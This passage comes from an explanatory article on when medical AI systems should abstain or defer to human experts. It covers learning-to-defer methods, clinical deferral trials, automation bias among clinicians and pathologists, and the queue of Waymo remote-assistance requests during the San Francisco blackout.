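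Their training data gave the final diagnosis but not the moment when it became clear. To find that moment, they had a diagnostic model make eight predictions at successive points in each conversation. The moment to commit was the earliest point from which at least six of the eight were always right. Ge and colleagues trained the assistant to wait until then, and refined it with reinforcement learning. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4.5, and never giving one cost 1.5. Leaving aside the separate rewards for speed and stability, naming a diagnosis beats staying silent when

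*p* − 4.5(1 − *p*) > −1.5,

or when the chance of being right, *p*, is above about 55%.

On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, the assistant's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 75.0% for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning mode switched off. The assistant made that diagnosis about a fifth of the way through the conversation. On 69 doctor–patient conversations from medical exams, the assistant scored 51.2%, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.6% and GPT-6 Sol scored 48.8%. In these figures, a conversation without a diagnosis counts as a failure, even when the evidence never becomes clear.

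A clinician certified in emergency care also worked through the 60 simulations. In the run used for comparison, the assistant's first diagnosis was right more often than the clinician's (75.0% against 68.3%), but the clinician did better after the whole conversation (90.0% against 80.0%). The clinician rated the assistant's behaviour as helpful in 35 simulations and harmful in 20. That is a high rate of harm for a system meant to wait when appropriate, although the ratings came from one person, who knew the correct diagnoses when making them.

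### Does training models to abstain work?

Training can also teach a model to abstain by itself. A method called R-Tuning finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to express doubt about them. Another, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Such methods do reduce errors. But a model that withholds answers at random also makes fewer errors, so Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same answer rate, *a*. The share of given answers that are wrong is then

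*r*₀/*a* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × *G*_dis,

where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 30 answers, 25 of which would have been wrong, so 15 of the remaining 70 are wrong, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects four of those 15, the error rate falls to 16%, but the model has become no better at choosing what to withhold.

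Zhang and colleagues found roughly that. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. A semantic-entropy threshold on the original model reached 84.6% without any training, while a threshold on plain token probabilities reached only 59.5%. TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same answer rate, and its remaining advantage over the semantic-entropy threshold came from giving better answers.

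They then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The lead over TruthRL is weak evidence that the new approach is more accurate, since it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. Its clearer advantage is that a hospital could change the probe's threshold for withholding answers at any time. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstention.

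Training a model to abstain lowers its error rate, but there is little evidence that it helps the model recognise its own errors better than a good confidence score does. This matters more for rare diseases than it does on average, because training for accuracy can't supply facts that nobody has documented. Most of the improvement would have to come from choosing which answers to withhold.

### Which tests contain rare cases

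Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that somebody could answer with the right information.

| Test | Why a model might need to hold back | Truly rare cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Missing details, false premises, unknown answers | Not selected for rarity |
| Guo and colleagues | Right answer removed from the options | Not selected for rarity |
| Yang and Wu | Part of the patient's record hidden | No, synthetic cases of 49 listed conditions |
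| Ge and colleagues | Conversation not yet finished | No, but six test diagnoses were missing from training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model likely to be wrong | No, general factual questions |
| *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* | Abstention not tested | Yes, 10,892 rare diseases |

The six diagnoses missing from Ge and colleagues' training data include measles and sleep apnoea, which are not rare in the world. Six cases would also be too few to show much. Even if the assistant had got all six right, the zero-error bound on its error rate would be 39%.

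*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, could name the typical symptoms and causal genes of each disease on a list from the reference database Orphanet. The best commercial models recalled over 60% of the known gene associations but did worse on symptoms. Even so, when the diagnostic program LIRICAL used the models' symptom lists in place of expert-written profiles, it ranked diseases for 8,000 patients almost as well.

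The study measured what the models could recall, but did not test whether they became less confident when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing this by checking language models' stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases. The models already had all of each patient's recorded findings, so restoring a deleted detail could not have corrected their mistakes.

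## Learning when to defer to an expert

When a model abstains, the person who answers instead can also be wrong. Chow's rule for selective prediction doesn't account for this, because it assigns the same penalty to every case passed on. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed that a system should learn which cases its particular expert handles well. They called this learning to defer, and proved that selective prediction is the special case in which the expert does equally well on every case.

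One example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A selective system, which defers when its confidence is low, would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

### The optimal rule

A system that wants as few wrong answers as possible should defer when

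(chance that the expert is right) − (cost of asking) > (chance that the model's best answer is right).

A model should defer to an expert when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for consulting. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for a penalty of zero and note that a penalty is easy to add. A penalty of 0.1 means that ten consultations are as bad as one wrong answer. Both chances are for the case at hand, given the information available to the model. The expert may know more, perhaps from examining a patient, which raises the expert's chance of being right.

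In these invented cases, asking costs 0.1, or 10 percentage points:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Expert's chance | Expert's chance less the cost | Selective system that answers above 70% | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common infection | 80% | 85% | 75% | Answers | Answer |
| The expert's speciality | 75% | 95% | 85% | Answers | Defer |
| Melanoma without pigment | 40% | 30% | 20% | Passes it on | Answer |
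| Ultra-rare disease | 30% | 60% | 50% | Passes it on | Defer |

The rule picks the better of two options even if both are bad. The model's answer on the melanoma would be wrong 60% of the time.

### One classifier with an extra output

An obvious way to apply the rule is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare them. Mozannar and Sontag used a single classifier instead, with one output for each disease and an extra one for "defer". It learns as follows:

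1. The team collects training cases, each with the true disease and the expert's answer.
2. For each case, the classifier gives every output a share, and the shares add up to 100%.
3. The training loss is −log(share of the true disease). If the expert was right, the loss also includes −log(share of "defer").
4. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss. When the expert was wrong, this raises the share of the true disease and lowers all the others, including "defer". When the expert was right, the true disease and "defer" both pull for a larger share.
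5. On a new case, the classifier chooses the output with the largest share.

To see why this leads to the optimal rule, take a group of cases that the classifier cannot distinguish. Disease A is the true answer in 30% of them, no other disease is more common, and the expert is right in 60%. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these frequencies. The disease frequencies add up to 1 and "defer" adds 0.6, so dividing each frequency by 1.6 gives the shares. Disease A gets 19%, "defer" gets 37.5%, and the other diseases split the rest. "Defer" correctly gets the largest share, because the expert is right more often than a diagnosis of disease A would be. To include a penalty for asking the expert, the system can multiply the shares by 1.6 to recover the frequencies, then subtract the penalty from the expert's 60%.

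The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn the right shares. With limited data, a single classifier can still do better than two separate models. Mozannar and Sontag tested both on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who always identified five kinds correctly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the single classifier and the expert together reached 70.1% accuracy, versus 62.3% for the two-model method. But their theoretical error bound suggests that learning to defer takes more data than learning to abstain, because the system must also learn about the expert.

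### Three right answers against six

For rare kinds of cases, there may be too little data to tell whether an AI system or an expert is better. Suppose an AI system was right about 3 of 10 patients with a rare disease, and a specialist was right about 6 of 10. If the nine right answers were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would come up 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). These results therefore don't settle who should decide.

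Fisher's test assumes that the two groups of patients are separate. If the AI system and the specialist assessed the same ten patients, the comparison should use only the patients on whom one was right and the other wrong. The p-value is then between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on how many patients both got right. If the true accuracies were 30% and 60%, a team would need about 50 patients in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For ROSAH syndrome, one group of that size would include most of the patients ever reported.

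The hospital still has to send the next patient somewhere, and it doesn't need a p-value below 0.05 to choose the option that is more likely to be better. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, these results give a 90% chance that the specialist is more accurate. If asking the specialist has no downside, the hospital should defer. If asking is as undesirable as losing 20 percentage points of accuracy, the chance that deferring is the better choice falls to about 60%.

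This calculation treats the ten patients as one kind of case. A deferral system tries to estimate both chances separately for different kinds of patient, so each estimate is based on even fewer cases.

### Learning about an expert from a few answers

Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the expert's answer on every training case, which takes a lot of a specialist's time. But because the loss depends only on whether the expert was right, a team can collect answers on some of the cases and train another model to predict whether the expert would be right on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with 5,000 photographs that had answers from a simulated average annotator and 50,000 that had none. The combined accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models.

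*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduced the number of answers much further by learning about many experts together. Its method condenses a few of an expert's past decisions into a numerical profile. A single model for all the experts uses the profile to predict whether that expert would label a new image correctly. The method then fills in the missing expert labels and trains a deferral system on them. That system also takes the profile as an input, so it can adapt to a new expert.

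In the setting with the fewest labels, each expert had labelled only 20 photographs, two for each of ten classes. With 50 labels, the method closed most of the gap to a system trained on the experts' answers to every image. With 100 labels, the classifier and experts together were about 89% accurate, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone.

All ten experts were synthetic. Each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so one example per class would show which classes an expert got right. But a real doctor who recognises a disease 60% of the time, if tested on two examples, would have a 36% chance of getting both right, a 16% chance of getting both wrong and a 48% chance of getting only one right. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts who are consistently right or wrong on each type of case. It also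 needs the true label for every training image, and in the tests it received 50 labelled decisions from each expert before it began to defer.

Deferring to weak experts made the system less accurate than the classifier alone. When the experts knew only two of the ten classes, the main version lost 3.6 points, and simpler versions that didn't use profiles lost about 12.

The rare classes in tests of deferral can also have many more examples than rare conditions in medicine do. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a "long-tail" test, but each rare class had 50 training examples. The expert was another model, and the researchers did not reduce the data used to train the system when to defer.

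### Choosing what to send and correcting what comes back

An expert's chance of being right also depends on the information the expert receives. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both an expert and an extra piece of information to buy for that expert. The system must choose before seeing the information. For each expert, it finds which piece of information, if any, gives the lowest expected error plus fees, and then picks the expert with the lowest total.

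Suppose a radiologist is wrong about a kind of case 40% of the time, with or without a genetic test. A geneticist is wrong 50% of the time without the test and 20% with it. The system treats the cost of the test as equivalent to 15 percentage points of error. If both experts charge the same fee, the system should order the test and defer to the geneticist, for a total of 35 points (20 for error and 15 for the test), compared with 40 for the radiologist without the test.

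Buying every test for every training case would be expensive, so the method can learn from records that contain only some of the tests. Every record includes one expert's answer given without extra information, so the method uses that answer as a reference. It then learns how often every other option is wrong when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

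This lets a team spread the same number of purchases over more cases. In a fraud-detection test with 8,000 purchases, it reduced the average cost from 0.263 to 0.256. The gain is small, and the experts were all computer models. The method also needs the right answer for every training record, which the Undiagnosed Diseases Network doesn't have for most of its patients.

An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. A weather model that always forecasts two degrees too high, for example, becomes accurate once someone subtracts two degrees. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, built a system that learns such corrections. Its final answer is

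expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − system's own forecast).

The system sets the function it uses to correct the expert's answer before paying for that answer, and improves the function after learning the outcome. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues tested the system on one synthetic and three weather datasets. A combined measure of squared error and fees was 2–7% lower than for the best method that used the experts' answers unchanged.

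The experts were forecasting models and simulated sensors, and the outcome was known after every forecast. Diagnosis is harder because a system can't correct a diagnosis by subtracting a fixed error, as it can with a temperature forecast. It could learn that patients whom one doctor diagnoses with multiple sclerosis often have something else, but only after seeing many such diagnoses and their outcomes.

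### Tests on doctors' past decisions

Deferral has worked well on real clinical data for diseases with plenty of cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic program to decide when to defer to clinicians. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the program and the clinicians were right at each score. It smooths these estimates to reduce the effect of chance, and defers at the scores where the clinicians did better.

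The largest breast cancer test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred only selected cases to this process, CoDoC and the readers together found 68.3% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for the usual process, and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the women without cancer, compared with 3.9%. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

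CoDoC also improved three of five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but not the two best. For these two, Dvijotham and colleagues then tuned a very flexible deferral rule on the test cases themselves, which should give the best result that confidence scores allow, but it brought almost no gain. Both programs were already much better than the radiologists, and their scores gave little indication of when a radiologist would do better.

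CoDoC needed few positive cases to learn when to defer. After learning from 26 cancers in one US dataset, it matched the radiologists' detection rate with fewer false alarms, although the test set contained only about 30 cancers. However, the underlying AI model had learned from many more cases, and every cancer was of a familiar type. All these tests used past decisions, so their results depend on clinicians performing the same way when they receive only the deferred cases.

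Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tried to reduce the number of deferrals by adding an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For detecting fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

### Cases that both get wrong

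A perfect deferral system would always choose whoever is right, but it would still fail when the model and the expert are both wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

1 − (chance that both are wrong).

Suppose an AI system and a specialist assess the same ten patients, and the AI system is right about three and the specialist about six. Both are wrong about at least one patient and at most four. Perfect deferral, which uses a right answer whenever either gives one, would therefore be right about six to nine patients. If it is six, the AI system adds nothing to the specialist's accuracy.

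Ilić, Marić and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients*, did not test a deferral system, but their results show how much one could gain on rare diseases. They wrote case summaries for 45 children with genetically confirmed bone and cartilage disorders, leaving out the genetic results. Two specialists agreed on up to three possible diagnoses for each child, and DeepSeek, a language model, also gave three. These are the numbers of children for whom the right one was among them:

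| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists right | 28 | 9 |
| Specialists wrong | 1 | 7 |

Perfect deferral, which would rely on whichever of DeepSeek or the specialists was right in each case, would have been right about 38 children, only one more than the specialists alone. DeepSeek solved one of the eight cases the specialists missed, but it would have solved about five if its errors had been unrelated to theirs.

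Deferral could still have saved the specialists time, since DeepSeek diagnosed 29 children correctly. But the system would have needed a way to identify those 29, and DeepSeek's confidence ratings were little help. On a scale of 1 to 5, they averaged 4.83 for correct diagnoses and 4.45 for wrong ones. The specialists' ratings differed even less, averaging 4.88 when they were right and 4.63 when they were wrong.

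The specialists' advantage was greatest for the rarest diseases. They were right about 19 of the 24 children with ultra-rare disorders (defined here as fewer than one in 50,000 births), compared with 12 for DeepSeek and 10 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the specialists were each right about 18 of the other 21 children. In *Development and Validation of AI System for Tooth Detection and Diagnosis*, van Nistelrooij, Jurkáček and colleagues likewise found that their system beat dentists on common findings in dental X-rays but was less effective on rare ones. Both results favour deferring rare cases to specialists. However, the language models in the bone study date from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

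Errors overlapped much less in a study of bleeding inside the skull. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that AI programs detected all 12 of the bleeds that radiologists missed, and the radiologists detected all 45 that the programs missed. This lack of overlap, which the paper calls complete complementarity, would also be expected by chance. The programs missed about 4% of bleeds, so if the errors were unrelated, they would miss about 0.5 of the radiologists' 12 on average. Using the programs to find those 12 would also mean checking many false alarms, because they flagged 12.65% of the scans without bleeding.

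The two studies probably differ because the experts in them make mistakes for different reasons. Radiologists see bleeding often and know what it looks like, so many of their misses may be lapses of attention, which a program doesn't have. With an ultra-rare disease, the expert and the model may lack the same knowledge because both learned from the same few published cases.

### When the expert has never seen the disease

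The specialists in the bone study worked at national referral centres. By contrast, a family doctor with 2,000 patients has about a 2% chance of having any patient with a given disease that affects one person in 100,000. Even specialists may do no better than a model. In the Vanderbilt study, GPT-4o listed the final diagnosis for more patients than the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's physicians had.

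Some systems that are described as deferring to a person never check whether that person is likely to do better. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) introduces a language model that reads spinal MRI reports and passes the ones it is least sure about to a person, with its main reasons for and against a disorder. In the pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders judged the 30 reports the model was least sure about. The system chose these reports by the model's confidence alone, so it would pass on the same ones whether the reader was a leading spine surgeon or a student.

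Learning about experts in general doesn't fully solve this. Madras and colleagues suggest training on many people's decisions, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This makes labels easier to collect, but the system then learns how an average expert performs. CoDoC improved results for every English mammogram reader it was tested with, including those whose decisions it had not learned from, but all of them were professionals. A system trained on specialists' answers could badly overrate a generalist. It may also be slow to correct the mistake if it learns the outcomes of only some of its decisions.

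The optimal rule still applies when there are several experts, as long as the system estimates each expert's chance of being right separately. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly, the local doctor has a 5% chance and a specialist at a national centre has a 60% chance, but waiting for the specialist is as bad as losing 20 percentage points of accuracy. Deferring to the local doctor would be worse than using the model's answer, but deferring to the specialist would be better, because subtracting 20 points for the wait still leaves 40%. If the disease is new to medicine, however, the specialist's chance of naming it is close to zero, and the system can't learn that from past patients with known diseases.

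## How people and organisations handle deferred cases

A deferral system such as CoDoC learns how often experts are right from decisions they made without AI. It assumes that they will decide deferred cases in the same way and that someone will be free to take them. But people may decide differently when they know a machine has deferred a case, and an emergency may produce more deferred cases than the available people can handle.

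### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested the first assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians reviewed the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, chosen from a pool of 45. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for every patient. An AI model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant that the cause was likely.

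Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see all of the AI's scores and 134 to see a version that withheld some. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score.

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score, and added enough right ones to make up about 11% of the total, to simulate some of the mistakes a real system would make. A real system would make many more, because it wouldn't have the true diagnoses to check its scores against. They wanted to measure how clinicians react to a deferral, separately from how well a system chooses what to defer.

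These are the results for the conditions whose scores the system withheld, or would have withheld:

| | No AI | AI scores shown, mostly wrong | AI scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, clinicians gave more unneeded treatments and missed more needed ones than they did with no AI. Withholding the wrong advice removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. After a deferral, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one.

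The drop from 62% to 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the rise in missed treatments after a deferral is also statistically significant. The gap between 62% and 55% is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that deferral lowered accuracy overall. The researchers compared each AI group only with the no-AI baseline, so they did not test the five-point gain from withholding bad advice. Their registered plan named diagnoses as the main outcome, but their main results are for treatments. The results for diagnoses showed similar trends.

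The order of the cases is a further complication, because the patients without AI always came first. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both AI groups, so something the two groups shared, such as tiredness towards the end of a 20-minute survey, could explain part of the rise. Tiredness alone would not explain why unneeded treatments went up in only one of the groups. After collecting the data, the researchers also found a problem with how the survey selected cases. The clinicians were answering an online survey for a $50 gift card, with no patient in front of them.

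If deferring cases to clinicians does make them less accurate, that changes when a system should defer. Suppose a program deciding alone is right on about 58% of some group of cases, and clinicians working without AI are right 62% of the time. The program should defer if the clinicians stay that accurate, but it should decide the cases itself if deferral lowers their accuracy to 55%.

### Reading something into a blank

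Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making everyone in the deferral group tick a statement before continuing. It said that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. The researchers can't be certain that everyone who ticked the statement understood it.

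Another explanation is that the visible scores drew attention away from the blank. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure has a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may think less about pneumonia. This could explain why deferral did reduce the harm from wrong AI predictions in an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, *Role of human-AI interaction in selective prediction* (Bondi and colleagues, 2022). Participants in that experiment saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, so no partial set of predictions could distract them. The two experiments also differ in their subject, their participants and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

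Experience with AI may matter as well. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher, and their accuracy recovered fully when the AI withheld its wrong scores. If experience explains the difference, people could learn to handle deferrals. But the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between such groups.

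The results by length of training were less clear. Wrong AI scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians. Withholding those scores restored 13 points for the first group but only 2 for physicians. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 points in both groups when the AI deferred, so longer medical training did not seem to protect clinicians from misreading a deferral. Clinicians also rated patients as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 with no AI).

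### Writing the handover message

A hospital could replace "the model defers to you" with "Pneumonia not assessed. This is not evidence against pneumonia." Clearer wording is easy to introduce and worth trying, but the clinicians in the study had already agreed to a similar statement and the average error rate still rose. Changing the order of work might do more. In the survey, clinicians saw the AI's output before they entered any diagnosis. If they had to record a judgement on all three conditions first, they would consider each one before seeing that the AI had left one blank. The system could also hide every score whenever it withholds one, as in the conservation task, but clinicians would then lose the scores that were right. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training in what a deferral means. They did not compare any of these options in their experiment.

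It isn't even clear that a doctor should ignore a deferral. How much it should change the doctor's mind depends on

(chance of deferral if the patient has the disease) / (chance of deferral if not).

A deferral leaves the odds unchanged only when this ratio is 1. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 2% chance of a certain rare disease, and the system defers on 60% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. The ratio is 6, so a deferral raises the odds of the disease from 2:98 to 12:98, and its probability from 2% to about 11%. When a system defers because a case looks unfamiliar, the doctor has a reason to suspect something unusual. The clinicians in the study seem instead to have become more likely to find nothing.

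A useful message would therefore include the reason for the deferral. A blurred scan might call for a new scan, a near tie between two known diseases for a test that separates them, and a patient unlike any in the training data for a referral. The system for spinal MRI reports described earlier already passes on its main reasons for and against a disorder. But reasons can also mislead, because a list of arguments for one disease suggests that diagnosis to the doctor even if the system officially gave no answer.

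### A cancer that most pathologists never studied

The clinicians in the respiratory study knew the diseases well. Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul tested AI advice on a less familiar one, fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma. Most pathologists did not learn about this kidney cancer in training, because the World Health Organization first listed it only in 2016. It makes up less than 0.4% of kidney cancers, spreads fast and looks like several other types. Confirming it takes genetic or other special tests, which doctors order only if they suspect it. According to a Korean news report on the study, *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디* (정, 2026), doctors had suspected it from the start in only 36% of the hospital's 39 patients.

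The team trained an AI model with only 19 slides of the rare cancer, alongside many more of other kidney cancers. Then 21 pathologists and trainees read the same 30 slides twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's answer and once without. Half of the slides showed the rare cancer. Median accuracy was 60.0% without the AI and 73.3% with it. The AI alone was wrong about five of the 30 slides, an accuracy of 83.3%, so most of the doctors would have done better on these slides by copying its answers.

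The researchers divided the doctors into 14 "receptive" and seven cautious ones. The receptive doctors benefited more when the AI was right, but the typical receptive doctor also gave the AI's answer on 80% of the slides it got wrong, compared with 60% for the typical cautious doctor. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers formed the groups from how the doctors had used the AI. Each doctor saw five wrong AI answers, so the gap is one slide. The researchers report that the types were unrelated to the doctors' experience or speciality.

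An 80% rate of accepting errors sounds alarming, but it includes slides that the doctor also got wrong without AI. Pairing each doctor's two readings of each slide gives 630 pairs and separates the two:

| AI's answer | Doctor's answer without AI | Pairs | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 367 | 331 (90%) |
| Right | Wrong | 158 | 91 (58%) |
| Wrong | Right | 37 | 22 (59%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 68 | 8 (12%) |

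Doctors gave the AI's wrong answer 75 times, but in 60 of those cases they had made the same mistake without it. In the other 15, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because doctors also went from right to wrong in 10% of the pairs where the AI agreed with their right answer.

The table also implies that if the AI had withheld exactly its five wrong answers, and the doctors had read those slides as they did without AI, they would have been right in 37 of 105 readings (35%), compared with 30 (29%) when they saw the wrong advice. Even perfect deferral gains little here, because doctors found the same slides difficult. Without AI, they were wrong in 65% of readings of the slides the AI got wrong, and in 30% of readings of the slides it got right. For this cancer, it is more sensible for the AI to request the confirming test than another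 opinion on the same slide, which would add little.

Half the slides showed the rare cancer, so the doctors also learned to trust the AI under unrealistic conditions. In the study, 13 of the AI's 16 alarms were right. Among 1,000 kidney cancers in ordinary practice, about four would be of this type. At the same error rates, the AI would find three or four and raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. The real figure would probably be higher, because the researchers chose other cancers that were hard to tell from this one. Still, a doctor who accepted an alarm as readily in the clinic as in the study would usually be wrong.

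AI advice also made the doctors agree with one another more. Their agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is welcome when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, a second pathologist who has seen the same advice is less likely to catch the error. A hospital that relies on second opinions therefore has a reason to show the AI's answer to only one of the two pathologists.

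Time pressure may increase the influence of AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested 28 pathology experts and found that AI advice turned 7% of answers from right to wrong. When the experts had to hurry, their estimates shifted more towards the AI's. People have to hurry most when many deferred cases arrive together.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service.

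Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote member of staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until somebody answers. This is a deferral, and on a normal day it takes little time. The first lights failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. Then the numbers changed:

- At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot, because its own facilities had lost power.
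- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, which added to the congestion.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.

Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Over the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per vehicle, in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the others, fewer than 64, a person had to collect the vehicle.

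Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops were not all at dark traffic lights. Some were due to congestion, erratic driving by other people or routine causes such as a crowded merge, and nobody can be sure that a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Some of the vehicles staff collected were parked out of the way of traffic. These are fair objections to using the total to measure harm. The total also hides the worst cases, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. When the regulator asked how long the stops lasted, Waymo provided a timeline of the day but no durations.

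The company declined to speculate about the effect on emergency services but reported that first responders had to take over and move two cars. That count excludes any fire engine or ambulance that had to wait behind a stopped car or drive around it.

### How a queue builds

Waymo did not disclose how many requests arrived or how many staff were answering them, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute and the staff can answer 20. The queue grows by 10 a minute, and after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the end of the service, it contains

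(30 − 20) × 55 = 550 requests.

A car that joins the queue at that point waits 550/20 = 27.5 minutes. The staff still answer as quickly as before, and their answers may be excellent, but most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to be free.

In practice the queue would grow more slowly towards the end, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If all 829 cars were on the road and each moving car sent requests at the same rate, the number of new requests per minute would fall to 30 × (1 − *Q*/829) when *Q* cars were waiting. After 55 minutes the queue would contain about 239 cars, and the wait would be 12 minutes. The queue would eventually level off at about 276 cars, a third of the fleet, but only because so many cars were stuck. This estimate doesn't account for the effect of stuck cars on other traffic. They could make the junctions more confusing, which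 could lead the moving cars to send requests more often.

After the service ends, the staff still need 27.5 minutes to clear the 550 waiting requests, even if no new ones arrive. If the cars send 15 requests a minute while driving back to the depot through more dark junctions, the queue shrinks by only five a minute and takes 110 minutes to clear. Parking the cars nearby stops the requests sooner, provided they can reach a place out of the way.

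### Why deferrals arrive together

A company that planned its staffing from ordinary days would have seen little reason to prepare for the blackout in the example above, which brings 30 or more requests a minute for 55 minutes in a row. If requests arrive independently at an average of 10 a minute, a team that can answer 20 a minute would receive more than that in only about one minute out of 630, and would soon catch up. A minute with 30 or more requests would come about once in eight years.

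The calculation fails because the requests aren't independent. On an ordinary day, one car asks for help because of a badly parked lorry and another because of a street party, but in a blackout every car meets dark traffic lights at once. The cars also run the same software, so a situation that makes one of them unsure will probably make the others unsure too, whereas human drivers would be confused in more varied ways.

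The correlation ρ used earlier for patients from the same family or hospital can describe this. If each of *m* cars has a chance *p* of needing help in a given minute, the variance of the number that need it is

*mp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

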